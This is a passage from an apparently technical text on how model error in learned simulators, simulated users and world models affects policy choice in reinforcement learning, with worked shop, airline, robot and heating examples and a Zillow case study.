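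A model that overestimates success rates can still rank policies correctly. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when policies fail in different ways. Suppose that in the world, policy A succeeds 40 percent of the time and otherwise narrowly misses the object, while policy B succeeds 50 percent of the time and otherwise stops moving. If the model turns 30 percent of near misses into successes but correctly counts B's stops as failures, A scores 58 percent in the model and B scores 50, so the worse policy ranks higher.

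### Simulated users

Developers of customer-service agents face a similar problem, because an agent's results depend on how people respond to it. Testing with real people is slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model play the customer. The test is closed-loop, since the simulated customer replies to whatever the agent writes. The simulated customer is part of the transition function, and it too can make a task easier than it would be with real customers.

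*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 real people. The simulated users were more cooperative and gave more positive feedback than the real ones, and agents succeeded more often with them.

Cooperative simulated customers can change how agents rank. Suppose an airline is choosing between two agents that handle booking changes. The simulated customers always have their booking number ready, but 30 percent of real customers don't.

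| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the customer has the number | 90% | 85% |
| Success when the customer doesn't | 20% | 70% |
| Success with simulated customers | 90% | 85% |
| Success with real customers | 69% | 80.5% |

Agent P wins the simulated test by 5 points and loses by 11.5 points in practice. Running more simulated conversations would only make the airline more confident in the wrong choice, because none of them would include a customer without a booking number.

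Overly positive feedback from simulated users is harmless if it raises every agent's rating by the same amount, but if nearly every agent gets top marks, the ratings no longer distinguish an agent that people like from one they merely tolerate. An airline that used these ratings to train an agent would also learn little about what annoys its customers.

### Policies optimized after the test

A model that is accurate for existing policies may still be wrong about a policy that a planner later finds by searching the model. As an extreme case, suppose the shop's model includes last week's price and is correct about everything except repeated sales, for which it predicts 160 units instead of 110. The shop tries four calendars, none with two sale weeks in a row, and compares the results with the model's predictions.

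| Calendar | Weekly revenue in the model | Weekly revenue in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent full price | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One sale week in ten | $972 | $972 |
| One sale week in five | $944 | $944 |
| A sale every other week | $860 | $860 |
| Permanent sale (not in the test) | $1,120 | $770 |

On the four calendars in the test, the correlation is 1 and both the mean absolute error and MMRV are zero. But a planner that searches all calendars picks the permanent sale, which is worse than any of the four tested.

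None of the four robot comparisons includes policies optimized inside the model under test. In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues trained some policies inside their world models. Many improved on the real robot, but with prolonged training a policy could keep improving in the model while its real success rate fell. A high correlation across the original 18 policies therefore doesn't show that such a policy will work on the real robot, so the developer has to test it there too.

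## Planning with an allowance for model error

A planner that allows for errors in its model while it searches is less likely to pick a policy that depends on them. The three main ways to do this are to subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain, to plan for the worst case in a set of plausible models, and to vary the simulator during training so that a policy can't rely on one version of it.

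### Penalizing disagreement between models

To measure uncertainty, developers often train an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same records, usually with a different random resample for each. The models make similar predictions where records are plentiful but extrapolate differently where there are few or none. The spread of their predictions, u(s, a), therefore measures uncertainty about action a in state s.

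Uncertainty from a lack of data is different from randomness in the world. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes ensembles in which each network predicts both a mean and a variance. The variance represents noise that more data would not remove, such as ordinary variation in weekly sales. Disagreement between the networks comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate.

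Two methods from 2020 use this measure to learn from fixed records. MOPO has the agent maximize

reward − λu(s, a)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL ends a simulated episode when u passes a threshold, so the agent can't plan a route through poorly covered states.

Suppose the shop trains five flexible models that include last week's price. All five fit the recorded combinations exactly, so they all predict $1,000 a week for permanent full price. The records contain no repeated sales, and for those the models predict 100, 130, 160, 170 and 190 units a week. The average is 150 units, or $1,050, so a planner that used the average would hold a permanent sale. But the standard deviation of the five predictions is about 32 units, or $221. With λ = 1, the permanent sale scores $829 and the shop stays at full price. Any λ above 0.23 leads to the same decision.

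If λu(s, a) is always at least as large as the model's error in the discounted value of the next state, a policy's penalized model value is a lower bound on its real value. The chosen policy's real value is then at least as high as the penalized value of every other policy, so the planner does well if some good policy stays in states that the data cover. But nobody can check that the penalty is this large without knowing the error.

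Frauenknecht and colleagues use a method called Infoprop to get long rollouts from an uncertain model. Simulations with an ensemble commonly pick one network at random for each step, but this adds the disagreement between networks to the real noise. In a simple example, it made the simulated process much more random than the real one. Infoprop instead treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of the same quantity and combines them. It ends a rollout if the uncertainty at any step exceeds one limit or the uncertainty accumulated over all the steps exceeds another.

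Frauenknecht and colleagues used Infoprop to train a policy to race the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over unless it keeps balancing. After 11 minutes of real driving data, the policy clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with an engineer's model. They cite this as evidence that careful use of uncertainty makes learned models practical on hardware. But the two controllers differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ending uncertain rollouts.

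### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement among an ensemble's models can reveal missing data but not a missing variable. Suppose the shop trains its ensemble without last week's price. The shop sold 160 units in every recorded sale week, so every resample gives the same prediction for a sale week. It sold either 60 or 100 units in full-price weeks, so the average for those weeks varies slightly between resamples, by about 1.3 units or $13.

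| Ensemble | Policy | Average prediction | Disagreement | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With last week's price | Permanent sale | $1,050 | $221 | $829 |
| With last week's price | Permanent full price | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Without last week's price | Permanent sale | $1,120 | $0 | $1,120 |
| Without last week's price | Permanent full price | $956 | $13 | $943 |

In the memoryless ensemble, the better policy receives the small penalty, so raising λ increases the worse policy's advantage. Ending episodes when the models disagree strongly doesn't help either, because they never disagree during a permanent sale.

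Infoprop's assumptions exclude this case. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the models are flexible enough to represent the real dynamics and that their predictions are unbiased where the models disagree little. The memoryless models violate both assumptions, and a larger network with the same inputs would too. Confounded records cause the same problem. In the hospital example, models fitted to different resamples of the patients would all predict that withholding the drug saves lives.

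### Planning for the worst case

A planner can also consider a set of transition functions and choose the policy that does best under the least favorable one. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed dynamic programming methods for this problem, which researchers call a robust Markov decision process. The value of a state becomes

robust value(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over p of the expected robust value of the next state]

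where p ranges over the transition probabilities that the planner considers possible for that state and action.

A planner must choose between a safe action worth 5 and a risky one that yields 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The estimated probability of success is 0.6, so the risky action has an expected value of 6 and an ordinary planner takes it. If the probability may be as low as 0.45, the risky action's expected value is 4.5 in the worst case, so a robust planner takes the safe action.

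| True probability of success | Value of the risky action | Effect of choosing the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.5 | Gains 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | Loses 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | Loses 2.5 |

The safe choice therefore gives up 1 if the estimate was right and as much as 2.5 if it was too low, while protecting against a loss of at most 0.5. A planner that minimizes its largest possible regret would take the risky action, even though that action has the lower worst-case value. The safe choice makes more sense when a value below 5 would do serious harm, for example if it meant that a company couldn't pay its debts.

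More data can remove the conflict. About 41 independent trials with a 60 percent success rate give a 95 percent confidence interval from 45 to 75 percent. With 100 trials, the lower end is just above 50 percent, so the robust planner also takes the risky action.

Robust planning is closely related to the penalty. If the planner allows the probabilities to change by at most δ, using the earlier measure of half the sum of the absolute differences, the expected value of the next state can fall by at most

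δ × (highest next value − lowest next value)

In the example, δ is 0.15 and the values are 10 and 0, so the reduction is 1.5. The allowance is large where a mistake would greatly reduce the value and small where all the next states have similar values. An ensemble's disagreement about the next state doesn't reflect this difference unless the developer converts it into value.

In *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel review several ways of defining the set, including limits on δ and on the Wasserstein distance. They also show that the loss from using a wrong model disappears under mild conditions if δ goes to zero, but that weaker kinds of convergence to the true model require further restrictions on the dynamics. A misspecified model may not approach the truth, however many records the analyst collects.

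The usual methods let the probabilities take their worst values separately for every state and action. This lets a planner work backwards one step at a time, but it can be far too pessimistic over a long task. If a robot must make ten grips in a row, each with an estimated success rate of 95 percent, it completes the task about 60 percent of the time. If each rate could be as low as 90 percent, the worst case is about 35 percent. The ten estimates are unlikely to all be too high if their errors are independent, but they could easily be if the errors share a cause, such as a worn gripper.

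The set of models also has to include the true one. Suppose the shop keeps its memoryless model and allows for demand up to 20 percent lower than predicted at either price. The worst-case revenue is $896 a week for a permanent sale and $765 for full price. The shop still chooses the sale, because cutting every policy's revenue by the same percentage doesn't change their order.

### Varying the simulator during training

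In domain randomization, a developer changes the simulator's settings from one training episode to the next, and the policy learns to do well on average across the different settings. In robotics, the settings might be the weight of an object, the friction of the floor or the delay before a motor responds. Suppose a robot has to lift cups that weigh between 200 and 400 grams. A policy trained only on 300-gram cups may learn to grip just hard enough for that weight and drop anything heavier. If the weight varies during training, the policy has to learn a grip that also works for 400 grams, or learn to judge the weight from how the arm moves.

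Randomization is usually less cautious than robust planning because the policy maximizes an average. If the success rate in the earlier example varies evenly between 0.45 and 0.75, the risky action is still worth 6 on average, so the policy takes it. Neubay, the method with 100 learned models, randomizes without a hand-built simulator by using a different model for each rollout.

Frauenknecht and colleagues describe randomized simulation as the common approach in robot learning and credit it with successes in drone racing and walking robots. They also note that building a simulator that is both fast and accurate takes a lot of work and may be impossible for tasks with a lot of physical contact. They add that choosing the ranges to randomize over is tedious, because a narrow range may leave out the real robot and a wide one can make the policy needlessly cautious.

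Randomization can account for an effect that nobody has measured, but only if someone thinks to include it. If the shop's simulator varied only the size of the response to this week's price, a permanent sale could still look best. If the developer suspected that sales reduce later demand and varied this reduction evenly between 0 and 60 units, repeated sales would average 130 units, or $910, a week, and the policy would learn to stay at full price. The real reductions, 50 units for repeated sales and 40 for full price, happen to fall within this range.

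### Robot policies trained inside video models

Robot developers now apply similar precautions to policies they train inside video models. These policies are usually vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the work below, a policy makes several attempts from the same starting scene inside the video model. A separate program scores the videos, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If the video model shows a grasp succeeding when it would fail on a real robot, training reinforces that grasp.

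*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem in three ways. It stabilizes the video model by always giving it the first real image of the episode along with its latest output. It starts some simulated attempts from recorded scenes close to where the policy tends to fail, so the model has fewer steps in which to drift before the important moment. It also runs the improved policy for real partway through training and refits the video model on the results.

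The table gives average success rates. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, so its physics simulator stands in for the world. The tests on two real robot arms used three tasks per arm and 30 attempts per task. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains policies inside a video model.

| | LIBERO, one demonstration per task | LIBERO, full demonstrations | Franka arm | Piper arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
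| Before training in a video model | 40.5% | 88.1% | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 92.4% | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% | 80.0% | 28.9% |

WoVR and WMPO used the same number of recorded attempts on LIBERO, but WoVR used a larger video model, which may explain part of its advantage. Another experiment separates the effects more clearly. It used two groups of LIBERO tasks on which the original policy averaged 50.0 percent.

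| Version of WoVR | Average success |
|---|---|
| Video model trained on 1,500 attempts by the old policy | 75.8% |
| Video model trained on 2,500 attempts by the old policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 attempts by the old policy and 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |
| Same data, but every simulated attempt starts at the beginning | 79.7% |

An extra 1,000 attempts by the old policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 by the improved policy added 6.7. Before the refit, the policy's success rate in the video model could keep rising while its rate on LIBERO lagged behind, but afterward the two rates tracked each other more closely. The refit supplies data on situations that the new policy creates, whereas an ensemble trained on the old data could at best mark those situations as unknown.

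*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks. It also changes how the policy explores. Independent random changes to successive movements make the arm jitter, which worsens the video predictions, so *WoVR+* applies the same random change to a whole short sequence of movements. On one simulated task, the success rate after training was 92 percent with the shared change and 74 percent with independent ones.

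On six real tasks, WoVR+ raised the average success rate from 39.2 to 55.8 percent, with 20 attempts per task. The researchers then trained a policy to pack a phone into a box, a four-stage task that takes about 70 seconds. When the model generated the whole task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated success in the later stages. The researchers therefore compared several ways of starting the simulated attempts. Each result comes from 20 real attempts at the complete task.

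| Training in the video model | Real success |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Start at the beginning, reward only for the finished task | 50% |
| Start at the beginning, reward for each stage | 55% |
| Start near the last stage only | 50% |
| Start at recorded stage entries, as often as the policy reaches each stage | 20% |
| Start at recorded stage entries, equally often for each stage | 75% |

The version that scored 20 percent also used shorter rollouts, so they can't explain the whole gain. That version completed the final stage in only 4 of the 18 attempts that reached it, compared with 15 of 16 for the best version. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving the policy enough practice on the final stage.

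Zhou and colleagues also compared WoVR+ with training directly in the environment on two simulated tasks. With random starting positions, their multi-camera WoVR+ policy succeeded 91.8 and 93.8 percent of the time. Direct training reached 68.8 and 79.3 percent with a similar budget of attempts, and 94.5 and 98.8 percent without that limit. The video model saved many attempts in the environment, but enough direct training still gave a better policy.

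### A penalty for unreliable video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, use a penalty that doesn't depend on disagreement. They had a video model predict the results of recorded actions and compared its clips with the real recordings. A second network then learned to estimate how unreliable a clip is without seeing the real outcome. During policy training, its score H, between 0 and 1, reduces the reward:

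adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × reward

With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, the reward for an apparent success is 0.85 instead of 1. The adjustment favors reliable successes over doubtful ones. But the adjusted reward is never negative for any α up to 1, so the reward for even a very doubtful success is at least as high as for a correctly predicted failure.

Because the second network learns from actual prediction errors, it can in principle detect mistakes that all members of an ensemble would share. In a test on 50 clips, people judged 18 to be faulty. When a faulty clip was compared with a sound one, the network gave the faulty clip the worse score about 94 percent of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31 percent of the time, so the faulty clips tended to score better on image quality. Even so, image quality makes up a quarter of the network's training target.

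This approach also needs data from the relevant situations. If the shop trained a similar error detector with last week's price as an input, the detector would learn that the memoryless model predicts too many sales after a sale week, but it would have no data on two sale weeks in a row.

The table compares policies trained with and without the penalty on three groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Tasks | No penalty | α = 0.3 |
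|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |

On the Goal tasks, α = 1 raised success to 66.2 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that these tasks need a stronger penalty because their videos contain more errors. They may be right, but the differences could also be noise, since success fell with a moderate penalty and rose with a strong one. The paper is inconsistent about whether they chose α separately for each group, although its main comparison uses the Goal result for α = 0.3.

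On a real humanoid robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and WoVR in 29. The difference is too small to show which is better. The LIBERO comparison used a version of WoVR that didn't include refitting on the new policy's attempts.

### Repairing the model from preferences

Penalties steer the policy away from doubtful predictions without correcting them. With RENEW, Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose to correct the model by asking people which of two predicted transitions is more realistic. Someone who can't demonstrate how to drive a robot through a maze can still recognize that a transition in which it passes through a wall is unrealistic.

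The method adjusts the model so that it gives the preferred transition a higher probability. If L₁ and L₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to two transitions, the method takes the chance that a person prefers the first to be

1 / (1 + e^(L₂ − L₁))

and trains the model to make the recorded answers likely. The question has to be about realism. If people chose the more successful run, they might prefer the one that goes through the wall, because it reaches the goal sooner, and their answers would reinforce the error.

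RENEW concentrates its questions on states where the three models in its ensemble disagree. The table shows the share of transitions that the models predicted correctly in mazes of different sizes, before and after 1,600 answers.

| Maze | Before | Questions chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
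| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In a box-pushing puzzle, random questions made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random questions can overwrite correct predictions.

However, a program that knew the true rules, rather than people, gave all the answers, and it made no mistakes. Preferences also carry little information. In most tests of training a model from scratch, a million answers gave lower error than 1,000 recorded transitions, but the method needed far more than 1,000 answers to reach comparable error. The experiments measured prediction error and disagreement, and didn't test whether planning with the repaired models gave better policies.

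The method suits errors that people can recognize, such as a vanishing cup. Few people could tell whether 110 or 160 units is the more realistic figure for a second week of sales. RENEW also wouldn't lead to any questions about the memoryless shop's error, because its models agree there.

### How much caution costs

Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that penalties limit what an agent can learn by keeping it close to situations the data already cover. The 2025 experiments with Neubay give this view some support. Without a penalty, Neubay scored nearly as well on the walking and running tasks as the best method that used one. But it fell far behind on the robot mazes, and even its most successful version stopped rollouts when disagreement was very high.

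Caution can also prevent a model from improving. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from expert demonstrations and can also collect some of their own data. An agent that avoids states where its model is uncertain never collects the data that would reduce that uncertainty. When a disturbance later pushes the agent into one of those states, the model can't help it return to familiar ones.

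The method, RECON, keeps the cautious policy for doing the task and adds a second policy for exploring. It penalizes the cautious policy for disagreement, but rewards the explorer for reaching a state with disagreement if the model predicts that the cautious policy could return from that state to expert-like behavior. The explorer controls 150 steps of a 500-step episode. The table gives success rates for the cautious policy, averaged over three training runs.

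| Task | Cautious policy collects all the data | With an explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering through a maze (PointMaze) | 41.3% | 100% |
| Closing a faucet | 30% | 70% |
| Steering through a U-shaped maze | 40% | 45% |
| Opening a drawer | 100% | 100% |
| Hammering | 0% | 2.5% |
| Pressing a handle | 75% | 70% |

The large gains are on two of the six tasks, and with only three runs, chance could have a large effect on the results. For example, the faucet policy succeeded 85 percent of the time with a delay added to the controls, but only 70 percent without it. The cautious policy performs the task in both columns, so the experiment is evidence against cautious data collection, not against using a penalty when choosing the final policy. Exploring wherever the models disagreed, without considering whether the agent could recover, gave worse results later in training.

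Other evidence favors caution, especially where failures do serious harm. HaWMPO's penalty added 8 points on the Spatial tasks. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a method, Dyna-SAuR, in which a safety filter replaces actions that would lead to failure or into uncertain states. They report about a hundred times fewer failures than with methods that only limit the average number of failures. The filter becomes less restrictive as new data make more states familiar, so it should reduce performance less over time.

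The cost of a penalty that keeps the price at $10 depends on how many units a repeated sale would sell, which the shop doesn't know. If it would sell 110 units, the penalty costs nothing and avoids a loss of $230 a week. If it would sell 160 units, the penalty costs $120 a week until the shop tries the sale. The two-week test sale described earlier would cost $510 in the first case and only $160 in the second, so a shop that expects to keep selling the product for years has good reason to run the test.

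A developer can't choose the strength of a penalty from the model alone, since a larger λ always lowers the penalized value, even where the model is accurate. The best α for HaWMPO, for example, differed between groups of tasks. A developer who can't run real trials has to set the penalty by judgment.

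## Catching and correcting model error in operation

Once a policy acts in the world, every action produces a result to compare with the model's prediction. The planner can use the result to choose its next action, and a developer can use it to refit the model or withdraw the policy. How much this helps depends largely on how soon an error becomes visible.

### Replanning after every step

In model predictive control, the controller measures the current state, plans several steps ahead with the model, takes only the first action, and then measures and plans again. According to Gammelli and colleagues, the method emerged in the 1970s in chemical engineering, where processes were slow enough for the computers of the time to solve a new planning problem at every step. Robot controllers can now do this tens or hundreds of times a second.

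Suppose a controller has to warm a room from 10°C to 20°C and keep it there while the temperature outside is 0°C. Its model is

next hour's temperature = 0.8 × current temperature + units of heat

The real heater is weaker, adding only 0.8 degrees per unit. The model's plan uses 12 units in the first hour and 4 in every later hour. The table compares three controllers. The first follows this plan without reading the thermometer, the second replans every hour, and the third replans every hour and also adjusts each new prediction by the error in the previous one.

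| Hour | Fixed plan | Replanning | Replanning with error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6°C | 17.6°C | 17.6°C |
| 2 | 17.3°C | 18.8°C | 20.7°C |
| 3 | 17.0°C | 19.0°C | 20.6°C |
| 5 | 16.7°C | 19.0°C | 19.9°C |
| Eventually | 16.0°C | 19.0°C | 20.0°C |

Replanning removes most of the error because the controller adds more heat when the room is too cold. The room still stays one degree below the target because the controller overestimates the heater's effect by the same proportion every hour. Correcting the predictions removes the remaining error. After the first hour, the room is 2.4 degrees colder than predicted, so the controller lowers its next prediction by 2.4 degrees and heats more. The temperature overshoots at first, then settles at the target.

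Feedback works here because the effect of the error shows up in the thermometer reading within an hour and because the model correctly predicts that more heat makes the room warmer. Replanning alone would fail if the model instead underestimated the effect of heat by a large enough amount. If each unit of heat really added more than 2.25 degrees, each correction would overshoot by more than the last, and the temperature would never settle.

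The shop gains nothing from replanning. Its memoryless model uses neither last week's price nor the disappointing $770 result, so the shop plans a sale every Monday. Correcting for the last error doesn't help either. In the second sale week, the model predicts 50 units too many. If the shop subtracts 50 units from both predictions, a sale still looks better, at $770 against $456. If it corrects only the prediction for the price it charged, it behaves like the forgetful shop described earlier and also ends up with a permanent sale.

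Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, ran a small test of whether a replanning controller was exploiting its learned model. Their planner takes a few action sequences from a learned policy, improves them using the model, and replans at every step. They compared predicted and actual returns on a simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, for three training runs with ten test episodes each. The differences were quite small. They suggest that the short prediction horizon and the replanning may explain this, but the test didn't include a version without replanning. It also provides little evidence about policies that perform well, because the method averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000 on this task in the same set of experiments. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, a related method overestimated the value of its policy early in training and underestimated it at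 the end.

### Collecting data under the new policy

If the model is wrong in the same way at every step, the developer has to change the model. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse which data to use. They first consider a developer who collects data once, fits a model and optimizes a policy. Compared with any other policy, the new policy's extra cost is at most

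planning error + ½ × (c_new + c_other) × H × model error on the data

H grows with the square of the effective horizon. For each action in each state, divide how often the new policy takes it by how often that combination occurs in the data; c_new is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy spends half its time in a situation that makes up 1 percent of the data, c_new is at least 50, and the bound multiplies the model's error by at least 25. For the permanent sale, c_new is infinite. c_other is the same ratio for the comparison policy.

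Ross and Bagnell remove c_new from the guarantee by repeating three steps:

1. Find a good policy under the current model.
2. Collect new data, half from running this policy and half from a fixed exploration source.
3. Refit the model on all the data collected so far.

The exploration half of the data keeps the model accurate in situations that the current policy avoids but a better one might use. It can come from expert demonstrations or from an existing policy with some random actions added. No data source can remove c_other, because a developer can't expect to match a policy that spends its time in situations the data rarely cover.

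Engineers had long worked in roughly this way, but earlier guarantees assumed that some setting of the model's parameters matched the real system. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee also covers misspecified models, if some available model predicts the collected data well and the exploration data resemble what a near-optimal policy would encounter.

A shop whose model includes last week's price meets the first condition. Suppose this model wrongly predicts 160 units for a repeated sale. The shop starts a permanent sale, sells 110 units in the second week, refits the model, and returns to full price in the third. The mistake costs $510, the same as the deliberate two-week test described earlier. A memoryless model can't fit both 160 and 110 units at the same price, so the guarantee is weak for a shop that uses one, however long it collects data.

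### When the world changes

Refitting on all past data assumes that the world stays the same. Suppose a new competitor permanently reduces the shop's full-price demand from 100 units to 80. If the shop averages 100 weeks of full-price records from before the change and ten from after it, its estimate is 98.2 units. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of about 20 units, the standard error is only 1.9, so the shop would be very confident in an estimate that is 18 units too high.

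Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, for a type of model that reports its own uncertainty. They show that old data shift the model's predictions toward past dynamics without increasing the reported uncertainty. To address this, they discard old data, either by emptying the dataset at fixed intervals or by keeping only the most recent episodes.

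Keeping less data makes the estimates noisier. If the shop used only its last ten weeks, its estimate would average the correct 80 units, but with a standard error of 6.3. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, Iten and colleagues bound the total loss over N episodes by

N / √p + p^(3/2) × P

where p is the number of episodes kept and P is the total change in the dynamics. The first term is the cost of having little data and the second the cost of using old data. Their sum is lowest when p is proportional to √(N/P), so if the world changes four times as much over the same period, the developer should keep half as many episodes.

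The researchers tested the periodic reset on a small remote-controlled racing car that had to turn and park. At full power, the best method was to slide into place. From the fourteenth episode, they gradually reduced the maximum throttle until sliding no longer worked. After 30 episodes, the car could park with a model that used only recent data, but not with one that used all the data. In the simulated tests, they tuned how much data to keep to suit the task. They tested gradual weakening of the motors, but not sudden or seasonal changes. When changes are seasonal, discarding old data can remove records of conditions that will return, such as a retailer's only record of December.

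An agent can miss an improvement in the world even if it deletes old data. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained agents in a maze where a shortcut crossed lava. When the lava became safe, Dreamer, an agent that plans with a world model, never found the shortcut. It adapted fully in the opposite case, when safe lava became harmful. This is probably because an agent that avoids lava gets no new data about it. Iten and colleagues' planner should be less likely to miss such improvements, because it adds a reward for visiting uncertain states, and discarding old data makes long-avoided states uncertain again.

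### Monitoring and fallback policies

An operator can detect errors early by recording the state, the action and the model's prediction at the time of each decision. Recomputing the prediction later with a refitted model would give a different value and hide the original error. The operator then tracks the gap between predicted and actual results and investigates when the gap passes a threshold.

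The threshold trades off false alarms against missed errors. Suppose the shop starts a permanent sale under its memoryless model, and weekly sales have a standard deviation of 20 units.

| Alarm rule | False alarms if the model is right | Chance of catching the permanent sale within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in any week fall short by more than 40 units | About one a year | 97% |
| Average sales fall short by more than 25 units, checked every four weeks | About one in 12 years | 89% |

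If the alarm comes after four weeks and the shop returns to full price, the sale has cost $970, including the dip in the following week. It cost $3,320 to wait for ordinary refitting to correct the policy. The alarm threshold should also allow for the shortfall that the optimizer's curse produces even when the choice was right.

The alarm should not rely on long-run totals, because errors can cancel in them, as they did under the shop's old calendar.

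Disagreement among learned value estimates can be an early sign of a poor result. On the running-dog task, Spieler and Behnke compared episode scores with the disagreement among five such estimates. The rank correlation was between −0.80 and −0.93, depending on the planner, so episodes with more disagreement tended strongly to have lower scores. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the error in the estimated value, at 0.46 to 0.68. It also does not reveal errors that all the estimates share.

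An alarm is useful only if the operator has another policy ready. The obvious choice is the previous policy, since its results are known. The operator has to keep it working and check that it can take over in the situations the new policy creates. The shop can always return to $10, although its customers will have stocked up and it will lose $400 in the first week.

A small gap between predictions and outcomes doesn't prove the policy is good. In the airline's spiral-down, forecasts and sales fell together, so the gap could stay small while the airline lost a quarter of its potential revenue. To detect such a loss, the airline would need to know what another policy would have earned.

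### Releasing a policy in stages

A company can compare the new policy with the old one by using a control group. It assigns the new policy to a small, randomly chosen part of its business and keeps the old policy in a similar part, as Amazon did in its inventory trials. It extends the new policy only if the results are good.

Suppose the shop belongs to a chain, and ten randomly chosen branches try the permanent sale while ten others stay at full price. In the first week, the trial branches earn about $120 more on average than the others. From the second week on, they earn $230 less each week. The standard error of each weekly difference is about $77. A manager who ended the trial after a week would probably expand a bad policy, but four more weeks would make the loss clear. The first stage therefore has to last long enough for delayed effects to appear.

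The control group also separates the effect of the policy from changes in the market. Suppose demand rises by a third everywhere during the trial. The sale branches then sell about 147 units a week, which is only 13 below the forecast and probably wouldn't trigger either alarm in the table. But they earn $1,027 a week, while the full-price branches earn $1,333.

Such trials can mislead when the groups affect each other. If customers switch from a control flight to a cheaper trial flight an hour later, part of the trial flight's gain comes from the control flight. The airline could reduce this problem by assigning whole routes instead of single flights.

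A developer can also hand over control gradually within each task. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how DAgger, a method for learning to imitate an expert, mixes the learned policy's decisions with the expert's in early trials, when the policy may be unreliable.

### Zillow's home-buying business

These methods are less effective when results arrive long after the decisions. Zillow, a US property-listing company, spent three and a half years buying homes to resell through its Zillow Offers business. In its results of November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business because "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated." It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for.

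On its earnings call the same day, Zillow Group (2021) said that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. The company had tested the idea on historical data and in simulations. It aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold, but its margin was 5.76 percent in the second quarter, and it expected a loss of 5 to 7 percent in the fourth.

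The target range could have served as an alarm threshold, and the second-quarter profit was already well above it. A company that investigates only losses would ignore this signal, even though an unexpectedly high profit is also evidence that the forecasts are wrong.

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. At that rate, a company that waits three to six months for its first sales buys roughly 10,000 to 19,000 homes before it can compare a forecast with a sale price. Zillow didn't have to wait for every sale, since it based the $304 million write-down on revised estimates of future prices. But it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had already agreed to buy but didn't yet own.

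Besides forecasting problems, Zillow cited a backlog in processing homes, the capital needed to expand, and the fact that only about 10 percent of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to it. AP's *Zillow to stop home-flipping amid pricing 'unpredictability'* (2021) recounts that Zillow had paused its buying two weeks earlier and blamed a shortage of labor and supplies. On the call, its chief executive, Rich Barton, considered adjusting the models and carrying on, but rejected this because he expected more unpredictable shocks.

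One can also read the case as an example of the optimizer's curse. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a buyer whose errors average zero over all its offers will still overpay, on average, for the homes it buys. Zillow didn't give this explanation in its results, and Barton didn't give it on the call. This kind of selection should also reduce margins in every quarter, so the second-quarter profit suggests that it wasn't the only cause. Barton described errors in both directions, which fits a failure to predict the market as a whole.

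### When correction comes too late

Monitoring and refitting can improve only later decisions. If a catalogue company's policy slowly drives customers away, the loss may take several seasons to appear in sales. The company can watch for earlier signs, such as requests to stop mailings, but it first has to show that these predict lost sales.

Rare harm is difficult to detect because a policy can run for a long time before causing it. A heating policy that causes a fire on one day in 1,000 has a 69 percent chance of running for a year without one. Before the first fire, its predicted and actual costs may match perfectly. Running the policy in many buildings would reveal the risk sooner, but only by causing fires.

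Some model errors can be detected only when it is too late to prevent the harm. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car whose controller plans too few steps ahead and brakes too late to avoid an obstacle. A standard remedy they describe is to require every plan to end in a state from which the controller can continue safely. But the controller still uses the model to decide which plans meet this requirement. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 meters per second and, according to the model, can slow by 8 meters per second every second, so it needs 25 meters to stop. If the road is wet and the car can slow by only 5, it needs 40 meters. A controller that starts to brake 25 meters from the obstacle will measure the error almost immediately, but the brakes are already fully on, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 12 meters per second. To avoid the crash, the controller must allow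 for a wet road before it needs to brake.
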